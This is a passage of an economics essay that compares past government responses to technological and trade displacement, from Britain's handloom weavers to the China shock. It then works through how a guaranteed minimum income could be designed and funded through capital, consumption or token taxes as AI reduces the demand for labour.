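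Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' wages mainly to the power loom, but the dates do not fit well. Most of the fall came before 1820, and Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against about 240,000 handloom weavers. Overcrowding in an easily learned trade probably caused much of the early fall. However, Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, places the collapse in the 1820s, when power looms were spreading quickly. He estimates weavers' incomes by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's costs from the price of the cloth.

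He also argues that the weavers' prosperity led to their later hardship. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1803, worked at about half the speed of a good hand weaver. It was profitable only because weavers had become so expensive, and because a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day with women on lower wages.

Even after their pay had fallen by more than half, the number of weavers rose slightly, to 250,000 in 1834, when Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. Some valued their independence and did not want to work under factory discipline. But most had few alternatives, since the cotton mills were not yet hiring enough people to absorb them and no other industry was booming.

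The weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage. The Commons rejected one in 1808, and in 1813 Parliament repealed the old laws that had let magistrates set wages. The 1835 committee documented the weavers' poverty thoroughly, but Parliament still did not set a minimum wage because it did not think it should regulate wages.

### Repression first, regulation later

Parliament moved much faster against workers who broke machines. On 11 March 1811, an armed band destroyed frames used to make cheap stockings at a workshop near Nottingham, in the name of a leader called General Ludd. The Victorian Web, a site on nineteenth-century Britain, puts the damage at about a thousand machines by February 1812. The attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, the government sent 12,000 troops, more than it was then using against Napoleon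 in continental Europe, and Parliament rushed through a law in 1812 that made machine-breaking punishable by death. The National Archives' *Record revealed* lists 17 hangings at York in January 1813. The main wave had already subsided by December 1812, partly because of the repression and partly because the economy had improved, according to EBSCO's summary.

The government passed a law, enforced by soldiers, about a year after the first attacks. It already had an army and courts, so it did not have to set up a new agency. It also agreed with the voters about whose problem this was, and fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832.

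The Factory Acts took far longer. By 1800 about 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills, many of them orphans under ten sent there by the authorities. The first Act, sponsored in 1802 by the mill owner Sir Robert Peel, limited apprentices to 12 hours' work a day and banned night work. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* attributes its failure to the use of volunteer inspectors, usually a magistrate and a clergyman, who often knew the mill owner socially. Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* adds that few of these inspectors ever sent in a report, and that mill owners increasingly failed to register. A House of Lords committee documented these problems in 1819. That year Parliament banned children under nine from cotton mills, but neither this Act nor another in 1831 had any serious means of enforcement.

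The Factory Act of 1833 finally created paid inspectors. According to the text on the Victorian Web, they could enter any mill by day or night, and the Act limited children under 11 to nine hours of work a day and 48 a week. But there were only four inspectors for about 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, and many owners evaded the law. With about 1,000 mills each, an inspector who visited one a day, six days a week, would have needed more than three years to visit them all.

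Even so, Parliament kept building on this Act, as UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes. In 1844 Parliament made owners fence off dangerous machinery, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day, though it needed further Acts to close loopholes that employers found. Children in other industries waited until 1867, 65 years after the first Act, when Parliament extended the rules to factories in general, provided they employed at least 50 people.

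The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, a major reform, made life harder for displaced workers. Many parishes had been topping up low wages with cash, and reformers blamed these payments for idleness and low pay in the farming counties. The Act tried to confine help for able-bodied people to workhouses, and to make conditions there worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. But in the northern textile towns, a slump could put thousands out of work within weeks. Workhouses could not hold them all, and many local boards went on paying cash. Parliament had acted only two years after setting up a commission on the problem, so the trouble came from a mistaken diagnosis rather than delay.

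The measures that people now associate with a successful adjustment came very late in Britain. Parliament set up local school boards in 1870 and made attendance compulsory in 1880. From 1897 injured workers could claim compensation without proving that the employer was at fault. State pensions followed in 1908. In 1911 Britain introduced the first compulsory national unemployment insurance, but it covered only about 2.25 million workers in trades such as shipbuilding and construction. Cotton workers were not covered until 1920, more than a century after the weavers' wages began to fall.

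### Bismarck's insurance laws

Germany industrialised later than Britain but insured its workers sooner. An 1871 law let injured factory workers claim damages, but they had to prove that the employer or a manager was to blame, which few could do. Under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and pensions for old age and disability in 1889. Workers and employers shared the cost of sickness insurance, while employers alone paid for accident insurance, which covered injuries regardless of fault. Bismarck had banned socialist organisations in 1878 and hoped the insurance would win their supporters over to the state.

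Germany took 13 years to go from the failed liability law to accident insurance, less than half as long as Britain took to go from a factory law to paid inspectors. The German system still did nothing for healthy people of working age who were replaced by machines, and Germany didn't introduce national unemployment insurance until 1927. Illness, injury and old age are easy to verify and would have existed without new technology. It is much harder to establish that someone lost their job because of a machine, and governments were slower to insure against this kind of job loss.

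### Farms and high schools in the United States

The move out of farming was far larger than the loss of handloom weaving, and people often cite it as proof that economies adjust. About 41 per cent of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, about 4 per cent in 1970, and under 2 per cent in 2000. Because the change took several generations, much of it happened when farmers' children chose other work, so a family could leave farming without any of its members changing occupation.

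The growth of American high schools is perhaps the best example of a society preparing people for new work while the old work was still disappearing. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz have shown that about 9 per cent of young Americans graduated from high school in 1910 and about half in 1940. Thousands of local districts paid for this from their own taxes, without a national plan. Offices and shops wanted people who could write and calculate, and parents could see what those jobs paid. But the expansion took 30 years, and it helped only people who were still young enough for school.

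American farmers waited more than a decade for effective federal support after crop prices collapsed in 1920 and 1921. Congress passed farm relief bills in 1927 and 1928, but President Coolidge vetoed both. Effective support began with the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which paid farmers to plant less. In the South, landowners collected most of the money, and many then evicted the tenants who had worked the fields that were now left unplanted. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm workers.

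### Telephone operators

Britain's weavers and America's farmers lived through so many changes at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of machines. The effect is easier to isolate for telephone operators, because the telephone company AT&T introduced mechanical switching one city at a time and usually converted each smaller city all at once. In 1920 operators connected most American calls by hand, one of the most common jobs for young women. By 1940 mechanical switching had replaced most local operators in exchanges serving over half the country.

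Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these dates to compare about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. They used the census to follow young women who reached working age after the switch and women who were already operators. To trace the operators through changes of surname, they used family trees from a genealogy website.

The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched, which removed nearly 2 per cent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Yet the share of this group in work did not fall, as more of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Operators' jobs fell by 0.66 per cent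 of the group's population, while the estimated change in total employment was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The data fit full recovery best but do not quite rule out no recovery.

Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years after their city switched, those who had been over 25 at the time were about 7 percentage points less likely to have a job than comparable operators in cities that had not switched. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had work a year later, many of them at lower pay and after a spell of unemployment.

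Feigenbaum and Gross also found that job losses tended to outweigh new jobs where the Great Depression had weakened demand, and in manufacturing towns that offered young women little other work. AT&T took decades to convert its network, but an operator in a given town could lose her job in a single night. The slow national pace still helped, because only a few towns were adjusting at any one time.

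### The China shock

The rise in Chinese exports from the 1990s was a trade shock, but to a furniture worker in North Carolina it looked much like automation, because someone else could suddenly make the same furniture for less. It also tested how well a modern state, with good statistics and a large welfare budget, could respond.

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets across the United States in *The China Syndrome* (2013). Some areas had specialised in goods that China began to export, such as furniture and toys. To measure China's growing capacity rather than changes in American demand, they predicted each area's exposure from China's exports to other rich countries. Every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade cut manufacturing employment by about 0.6 per cent of the working-age population. Chinese competition accounted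 for about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

Economists had expected people who lost jobs to Chinese imports to move away or find other work, but few moved. "On the Persistence of the China Shock" (2021) found that employment in the worst-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, although the surge in imports had levelled off around 2010.

In 1962, Congress had created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to imports. But workers had to petition the government and show that imports were to blame, and few received anything. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance contributed 23 cents of that, and disability insurance more than $8. In effect, disability insurance supported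 some people who had lost their jobs. A policy trigger based on a regional employment figure would have avoided the petitions. It would also have paid some people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but that may be acceptable.

### The lags compared

The table counts each lag from the year when lawmakers had clearly noticed the harm. Other starting points would change the figures by several years.

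| Change | Duration | Who lost | First effective measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton weaving moves from homes to factories, Britain | About 1806 to the 1850s | Handloom weavers | None in time to help them | No effective response |
| Children work in textile mills, Britain | From the 1780s | Children, especially orphans | Factory Act with paid inspectors, 1833 | 31 years from the 1802 Act, and longer in practice |
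| Factory accidents, Germany | From about 1850 | Injured workers and their families | Accident insurance, 1884 | 13 years from the 1871 liability law |
| Move out of farming, United States | About 1900 to 1970 | Small farmers and tenants | Farm payments, 1933, mainly for landowners | About 13 years from the price collapse |
| Mechanical telephone switching, United States | 1920 to 1940 and beyond, overnight in many towns | Existing operators, especially those over 25 | None aimed at them | No specific response |
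| Chinese import competition, United States | About 1990 to 2010 | Workers in exposed factory towns | Aid existed from 1962 but reached few | Still inadequate in 2019 |

In a 30-year takeoff, a government with a 13-year lag could complete two rounds of correction, while one with a 31-year lag could not complete any. But nineteenth-century lags probably overstate how long a modern government would need to pay people. In March 2020 Congress approved cash payments to most American households two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. The tax authority already had most people's details, the cause was obvious to everyone, and nobody blamed the recipients. The Chinese import shock lacked the last two advantages, and job losses from AI may lack them too.

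### How policy-makers handled comparable risks

All of these cases are about who bears the cost of a new technology. They reveal less about whether governments would prevent a catastrophe. For that, MIRI's 2013 study looked for past risks that resembled AGI in six ways:

1. The threat could become serious at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
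4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit all of humanity.

The case of the factory children fails most of these tests. Members of Parliament did not send their own sons into the mills, so they could ignore the problem without their own families suffering. Jonah Sinick, who did the research, rejected climate change as a comparison partly for the same reason, since he expected most of the harm to fall on poor people in poor countries.

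The 2008 financial crisis is a closer parallel to AI. Recessions hurt most businesses and workers, including many people in power, yet those in power failed to prevent this one. Sinick saw two causes that could recur with AI. Senior officials were too confident that unlikely disasters would not happen, and ignored warnings such as those of the regulator Brooksley Born about excessive borrowing. Some risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so everyone could assume that someone else was responsible. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because financial crises had happened before, preventing this one was mainly an American problem, hardly anyone's life was at stake, and some of the bankers involved received large bonuses.

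MIRI acknowledged that the work was shallow. Sinick based his reading of the crisis on a single book, by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. He summarised the first 100 pages of another book for the discovery that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which may be a case of surprisingly swift action. He thought that leaders made many poor decisions around the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that even a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war would count against them, but he warned readers not to take this guess too seriously. The study's search for famous crises was also biased towards failures, and more reading would not fix this, because a crisis that regulators quietly prevent rarely becomes the subject of a book.

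### What carries over to AI

In the happier cases, displaced workers moved to tasks that machines could not yet do. A simple identity shows why this was so important:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, so the average wage is 60. Machines then take over some tasks, which raises output per worker to 130 but cuts the labour share to 45 per cent, so the average wage falls to 58.5. New tasks for people push the labour share back up. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that industrial Britain had few such tasks until the railways of the 1830s, and that they became widespread only after about 1850. They add that workers also need the power to bargain for their share. British workers lacked the vote and the legal right to bargain collectively during the worst decades.

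AGI would by definition be able to do most of the new intellectual tasks as well. Ricardo raised this problem in an 1821 letter, writing that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work. The standard reply is that as long as computing power is scarce, firms will use it where it is most valuable and hire people for the rest. That may well keep people in work, but it does not guarantee them a decent wage, because no firm will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same task, and that cost would keep falling throughout a slow takeoff.

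The early years of a decades-long AI takeoff could therefore look like the spinning boom or the switch to dial telephones, with new jobs replacing the old ones. Politicians might then conclude, as Ricardo did at first, that machinery benefits workers, but this might no longer be true by the time they rely on it.

Past societies also had time to correct their mistakes. Britain left its factory children almost unprotected for three decades before it passed a better law in 1833. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between disasters that a civilisation can recover from and those that permanently remove its ability to recover. Every case in the table was recoverable for the country, though not for the weavers. A long delay in responding would be much more dangerous if some AI failures were irrecoverable.

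Finally, the countries in the table are not a representative sample. Britain, Germany and the United States came out of industrialisation rich and powerful, which is a large part of why their histories are so well documented. A list of survivors would show successful adaptation even if most societies had failed to adapt. The table also leaves out people who were harmed by the transition but did not belong to the society that adapted. The American cotton crop that supplied Lancashire's mills grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and the enslaved people who grew most of it were not covered by any British Factory Act.

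## How a guaranteed minimum income would work and be paid for

If competition from machines holds wages below what people need to live on, even people who find new jobs will need an income that does not depend on work. A guaranteed minimum income can take three main forms. A means-tested floor tops up low incomes to a fixed level. A universal basic income (UBI) gives everyone the same regular payment. A negative income tax pays the most to people who earn nothing and less as earnings rise.

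One formula covers all three:

payment = G − tY

The payment under a guaranteed minimum income is G − tY, and it never falls below zero. G is the guarantee, which a person with no earnings receives in full, Y is the person's earnings, and t is the rate at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise. Under a negative income tax with G = $12,000 a year and t = 0.5, someone who earns $10,000 receives $12,000 − $5,000 = $7,000, for a total of $17,000. Payments end at earnings of $24,000, where tY equals G. If t is 1, the scheme is a means-tested floor, and if t is 0, it is a universal basic income (UBI).

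| Earnings | Payment under a means-tested floor (t = 1) | Payment under a negative income tax (t = 0.5) | Payment under a UBI (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | $12,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $48,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |

The floor is the cheapest option but gives people the least reason to work. Anyone who earns less than $12,000 ends up with $12,000, so a part-time job that pays $10,000 adds nothing to their income. Lowering t lets people keep more of what they earn but extends payments further up the income scale, to $48,000 at t = 0.25.

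A negative income tax partly compensates workers for falling wages without anyone having to prove the cause. If a worker's earnings drop from $24,000 to $10,000, the $7,000 payment replaces half the loss, whether it resulted from an AI system, a foreign competitor or bad management. Workers would not have to file petitions, as they did for Trade Adjustment Assistance. However, tax authorities often learn what people earned only after the year has ended, and someone who loses a job in January cannot wait that long. A UBI avoids this delay because it requires only an up-to-date list of residents and their bank accounts.

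The definition of Y also matters more as work disappears. If Y covers only wages, a rich shareholder without a job collects the full $12,000. If it also covers investment income, the scheme pays the full guarantee to everyone with neither a job nor capital.

### Gross and net cost

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. That is about a sixth of American output, and nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest. The payment would still be slightly below the poverty line for a single person.

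This is the gross cost, and it overstates how much money would change hands. In a country of three people whose earnings are $0, $24,000 and $48,000, a UBI of $12,000 each costs $36,000, and a 50 per cent tax on all earnings raises that amount. The first person gains $12,000. The second pays $12,000 in tax and gets it back. The third pays $24,000 and receives $12,000. The net transfer is only $12,000, from the third person to the first. A negative income tax with the same guarantee and the same 50 per cent tax on earnings above $24,000 would leave all three with the same incomes, but the government's accounts would show spending of $12,000 instead of $36,000.

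Much of the argument about whether a UBI costs too much is about bookkeeping, but the tax rate has a real effect. In both versions, each person keeps only half of any extra dollar they earn. Voters may still accept one version and reject the other because of how large the budget looks.

The net cost also depends on which benefits the payment replaces. Dynan and colleagues cite a review that concluded that, compared with existing programmes, a UBI would send a larger share of the money to childless, non-disabled adults below retirement age, and much more to middle-income households. If a government paid for a UBI by abolishing existing benefits, many disabled people and poor families would be worse off.

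### The tax base when wages shrink

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing work. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND study (Price and Suresh, 2026), reports that individual income and payroll taxes brought in 84 per cent of American federal revenue in 2024. A later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026), estimates that about two-thirds comes from labour. This figure is probably lower because some individual income tax falls on investments. Britain is less exposed, with income tax and national insurance making up 42 per cent of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

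A simple model shows what happens if the labour share falls. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, and that the labour share is 60 per cent. Revenue as a share of output is

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15% = 24%.

If the labour share falls to 30 per cent and the tax rates stay the same, revenue becomes

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 15% = 19.5%.

To bring revenue back to 24 per cent of output, the government would have to raise the tax on capital to about 21 per cent. To also pay a minimum income worth 15 per cent of output, slightly less than the $15,000 UBI, it would need revenue of 39 per cent of output and a capital tax of about 43 per cent.

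Growth makes the payment easier to fund. If output and the rest of the budget both double while the payment stays fixed in real terms, the payment falls to 7.5 per cent of output and a capital tax of about 32 per cent is enough. If output doubles but schools, hospitals and the army cost no more than before, the old tax rates would cover everything, because 19.5 per cent of an output of 200 is 39, which equals the original budget of 24 plus the payment of 15.

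Governments rarely hold spending down like that. Dynan and colleagues find that federal revenue has shown no trend as a share of the American economy for six decades, and neither have most kinds of spending outside pensions and health care. As people grow richer, they tend to want better-paid teachers and newer hospitals, so a figure close to 32 per cent is more realistic. A payment that stayed fixed while output doubled would also halve relative to the average income.

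The model also assumes that output does not respond to tax rates, that the government can tax all capital income, and that the new payment replaces no existing benefits. The 15 per cent rate on capital is close to what Dynan and colleagues estimate for American income from AI. They estimate a rate of about 10 per cent on new investments that only just cover their costs, and about 28 per cent on existing assets and unusually high profits. Averaging the two gives 19 per cent, which they reduce to 15 to allow for evasion. The average rate on all income for the richest fifth of households is 25.9 per cent.

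In their most severe scenario, AI makes the economy 35 per cent larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be, 6 per cent fewer people work, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Federal debt is still lower than in official projections by 49 per cent of annual output, and it would be lower by 94 per cent of output if the same income were taxed at 25.9 per cent. But they warn that much of the gain from faster growth may be illusory, because the projections assume that a lot of public spending will grow more slowly than the economy.

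Others expect a smaller gain or even a loss. Fortune (2026) reports a warning from the Yale Budget Lab that AI could reduce federal revenue because capital is taxed more lightly than labour. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) estimates that even an optimistic AI boom would add only $1 trillion a year in net revenue by 2036, a fifth of the gross cost of the $15,000 UBI. ITIF, an American think tank that favours faster innovation, expects AI neither to reduce labour's share of income nor to destroy the tax base, and argues that higher taxes on capital would damage investment. If it is right about labour's share, AI would not shift income towards more lightly taxed capital, but a minimum income would still need funding.

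A slow takeoff would spread the tax increases over decades. If the labour share fell from 60 to 30 per cent over 30 years, a government could keep its revenue steady by raising the capital tax by about a fifth of a percentage point a year. To phase in the minimum income as well, it would have to raise the tax by nearly one point a year, while the people paying it grew richer and probably more influential.

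### Capital flight, tax competition and prices

A company that faces a 43 per cent tax in one country and 15 per cent in the next has a strong reason to move. Suppose each point added to the capital tax drives away 1 per cent of the capital income the country started with. Revenue from capital, as a share of the original output, is then

0.7 × k × (1.15 − k),

where k is the tax rate written as a fraction. This is highest when k is 57.5 per cent. Beyond that point, further increases drive away more revenue than they bring in.

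| Goal | Total revenue needed (% of output) | Capital tax if none leaves | Capital tax if 1% leaves per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing budget | 24 | 21% | 23% |
| Add a payment worth 15% of output | 39 | 43% | No rate is high enough |
| Output doubles, payment fixed in real terms | 31.5 | 32% | 48% |

In the second case revenue cannot exceed about 32 per cent of output, so the country could afford a payment of roughly 8 per cent of output, about half of what it wanted. This result depends heavily on how sensitive capital is to tax, and the figure used here is invented. If capital left at half that rate, a tax of about 53 per cent would pay for everything. Even so, the calculation suggests that moderate capital flight does little harm to a government that only wants to protect its existing budget, but could make a generous minimum income impossible.

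How much capital leaves depends on what other governments do. If two neighbours both charge 43 per cent, a company gains nothing by moving from one to the other. But each can attract investment by charging slightly less, which gives the other a reason to follow. Dynan and colleagues therefore expect that, without international coordination, higher capital taxes would raise less money and do more damage to growth. Physical investment offers some protection, since the owner of a finished data centre cannot move it. But the owner can build the next one elsewhere, or shift the profits on paper by assigning patents and software to a subsidiary in a tax haven.

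Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of policy ideas, includes a proposal by the tax scholar David Gamage that would make it pointless for a multinational to move its headquarters to a tax haven. It would treat the multinational and all its subsidiaries as one company and divide its taxable profits according to where its customers are, because customers are much harder to move than a headquarters.

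A tax on profits may also miss gains from AI that reach customers as lower prices. Suppose a law firm pays a lawyer $100,000, on which the government collects $30,000, and an AI system then does the same work for $10,000. If the firm has no serious competitors, it keeps the $90,000 it saves, and a 15 per cent profits tax raises $13,500. If rival firms use the same system, they all have to cut their fees, and the saving goes to the clients. Even a high tax rate would then raise little, because the firms make almost no extra profit.

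Price and Suresh base their scenarios on how AI is priced and whether displaced workers find new jobs. They find that higher corporate tax receipts would not make up for the lost taxes on labour unless corporate rates roughly doubled. They warn that if AI is cheap and widely available, falling prices could shrink tax receipts even if the economy produces as much as before. A payment fixed in dollars would then buy more, but the government would still owe as many dollars on its debts. Other prices could rise. AI cannot make more land in central London, so if everyone there has more to spend, landlords may take part of it in higher rent.

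### What to tax

A government could tax the spending instead of the profits. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, recommend this for the first stage of a transition to AI that can do almost all work. In the law-firm example, the clients would pay a consumption tax on the $90,000 when they spent it. Most countries could do this with their existing value-added tax. Of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only the United States has no national value-added tax.

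A consumption tax also falls on the people a minimum income is meant to help. With a 20 per cent tax on everything, a $12,000 payment buys goods worth only $10,000 before tax. Governments could exempt a basic amount of spending or raise the payment to compensate. A larger limitation is that the tax misses most of the income of very rich people, who spend only a small part of it, and an AI system that reinvests what it earns may consume nothing in the ordinary sense.

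In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a second stage, in which AI systems produce most of the economic value and also absorb a growing share of resources. Human consumption may then be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many trees to cut now and how many to leave growing for later. The right tax rate depends on how much people value income today over a larger income in future.

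Another option is to tax tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies usually measure use. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. This should be harder to escape than a tax on profits, since the government collects it where the customer is. Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxes on AI should distinguish between final services, such as a chatbot planning someone's holiday, and inputs to further production, such as a chatbot designing a factory, because taxing inputs discourages firms from producing efficiently. A tax on computing hardware does not make this distinction and could slow the growth that is supposed to pay for the minimum income. Some of its supporters want slower growth, to give society more time to adjust.

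Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes two other sources in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026. He writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a UBI or something like it could be "financed through taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". He also mentions giving everyone a capital account, a form of shared ownership. Governments have usually had to weigh redistribution against economic growth, but he bases his case on the expectation that powerful AI will make growth so strong that sharing it becomes the harder problem.

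He gives no rates and does not define "relevant companies". A bank that replaces half its staff with AI may gain more than the company that sold it the software. Dynan and colleagues consider it a daunting task to decide what counts as an AI firm or how much of a firm's profit comes from AI. Capital gains are easier to define, but investors can easily postpone the tax on them. American investors generally pay only when they sell, and if they hold an asset until they die, their heirs owe nothing on the earlier gain. Dynan and colleagues estimate that these rules bring the effective rate to roughly 9 per cent. Changing them might therefore raise more than a higher headline rate. Fast growth does not by itself prevent capital flight, since a very profitable company can still choose where to report its profits.

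Amodei proposes taxes that his own company would pay, which is some reason to think he is sincere. Anthropic has also acknowledged that taxes on tokens or computing would directly reduce its revenue, and has called for serious study of them. But a company can support an unspecified tax in a future emergency without paying anything today.

### Choosing before the outcome is clear

Google DeepMind published two assessments of economic policy in 2026, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. In the shorter one, an essay, company economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies. They consider each policy's effect on people's welfare and resilience, whether it would preserve their agency and democratic power, how well it would hold up in different scenarios, and how feasible it is.

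The paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares twenty-four measures on jobs, welfare and taxation in scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labour. Its method is automated, with multiple AI agents evaluating the measures. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that retraining scores 8 if disruption is mild and 1 if it is severe, a UBI scores 3 and 9, and a negative income tax scores 6 and 8. A government's largest possible regret is 8 points with retraining (9 − 1), 5 with a UBI (8 − 3) and 2 with a negative income tax (8 − 6). The negative income tax has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best choice in either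 case.

The formula for the payment makes that result plausible. If AI leaves most wages intact, few people qualify and the scheme stays small. If wages collapse, payments rise towards G for everyone with no other income, and the government does not need a new law. This is a better argument for the policy than the automated evaluation, which shows only how AI agents judge policies. However, the least-regret argument does not address funding. A negative income tax would cost most just as the wage taxes that fund it were disappearing.

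Anthropic responds differently to the same uncertainty, proposing policies that change as unemployment rises. The Economic Policy Framework that accompanied Amodei's essay, summarised on Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* page, recommends measures such as wage insurance and training grants at about 5 per cent unemployment. At 10 per cent, its priority is expanded unemployment insurance. It lists basic income only as an option for unprecedented unemployment, where Anthropic admits it is less certain of the right answers.

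Unemployment could be a poor guide to which level a country has reached. In Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario, the unemployment rate rises by only 2 points, because twice as many people stop looking for work and are not counted as unemployed. American unemployment, usually 4 or 5 per cent, might never pass 7. Anthropic advises governments to watch labour force participation, wages and the labour share as well. A negative income tax largely avoids the problem, because it depends on each person's income and does not need a national threshold.

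### The German debate

Germany already has a means-tested minimum income, so its debate is about whether to remove the conditions. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), an article for a network that campaigns for basic income, reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz, traditionally cautious about the idea, has acknowledged that AI could fundamentally change work and that basic income deserves serious consideration. Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital transformation, went further and suggested that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption.

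Germany's official forecast is much less dramatic. Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. That is a loss of roughly 53,000 jobs a year, out of about 46 million workers. Losses of that size would justify helping bank clerks and insurance staff move into whatever new jobs appear, but not paying everyone.

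Campaigners such as Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German group that supports basic income, want people to have a secure income before a labour market crisis begins. Slow responses to earlier transitions support acting early, since a payment system takes years to build. But a government could set up the system and start with a small guarantee, rather than commit to a full UBI based on a forecast that shows no net loss of jobs.

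### Wage insurance, retraining and public jobs

If most displaced workers can find other work, policies that help them do so are much cheaper than a universal payment. Wage insurance pays people who have to accept a lower wage. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance until the programme closed to people who lost their jobs after June 2022. Workers aged 50 and over received half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, so someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year. A negative income tax that ends at $24,000 would pay that worker nothing, despite the loss of a third of their income.

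Wage insurance also encourages people to go back to work, because they receive it only after taking a new job. Studies that Dynan and colleagues cite found that workers eligible for the American scheme were more likely to be employed than similar ineligible workers, and that their long-run earnings were not notably different. Amodei describes a more generous version that pays the whole difference. That would remove the worker's financial reason to prefer a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one, so employers could offer lower wages. Neither version helps people who cannot find any job.

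Retraining has a mixed record in the United States. The best results come from programmes that screen applicants, train them for industries that are hiring locally, and help them with practical problems. Dynan and colleagues also report that the training and other support under Trade Adjustment Assistance raised earnings for most of a decade before the effect faded, possibly because technology had changed again. In a slow takeoff, workers might have to retrain several times, each time for a smaller set of tasks that machines could not yet do.

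Scale is also a problem. Anthropic's 2025 collection includes a proposal to pay employers $10,000 a year for each trainee, and another for an automation adjustment programme that would start at about $700 million a year. At $10,000 each, the programme's starting budget would cover 70,000 trainees, while Price and Suresh model a transition in which AI displaces 10 per cent of the workforce, about 17 million Americans.

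A job guarantee would go further and have the government employ anyone who wanted work. In the 1930s the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million Americans out of a labour force of about 50 million, many of them on construction projects. Dynan and colleagues think construction now requires too much skill and machinery to repeat this, and suggest jobs caring for children and older people instead. Many people will want such care but be unable to afford it, and some of the work requires little training.

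The cost depends on how many people need the jobs. In the most severe scenario from Dynan and colleagues, 6 per cent fewer people would work, which would affect about 10 million Americans. Paying each of them $35,000 would cost $350 billion a year before supervision and equipment, about a fourteenth of the gross cost of the $15,000 UBI. If AI displaced half the workforce, the cost would approach $3 trillion, and the government would have to create some 80 million useful jobs that machines could not do better.

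Americans seem to prefer jobs to cash. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 67 per cent thought a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. Asked how people should get an income in that future, 39 per cent chose a public job programme, 31 per cent chose a UBI and 24 per cent were unsure. Nobody has lived through such a situation, and people who receive money without working may respond differently from what supporters of either policy expect. Experiments with cash payments have directly tested some of these responses.

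In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) drew on his work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz to argue that when redistribution is costly, governments should also steer innovation towards machines that raise the pay of low earners. Steering becomes less effective as labour's role in the economy shrinks, and he expects that societies will then have to rethink income support tied to work. Korinek is affiliated with Anthropic's research institute, though he gave the talk in his own name. His position suggests that in a slow takeoff, governments should support work while there is plenty of it and build up the minimum income as work disappears. The danger is that people would come to depend on the state for their income just as they lost the bargaining power that work had given them.

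### Countries without AI companies

All these calculations assume that lost wages turn into profits which the same government can tax. That will be false in many countries. Korinek considers income distribution between countries the most severe part of the problem.

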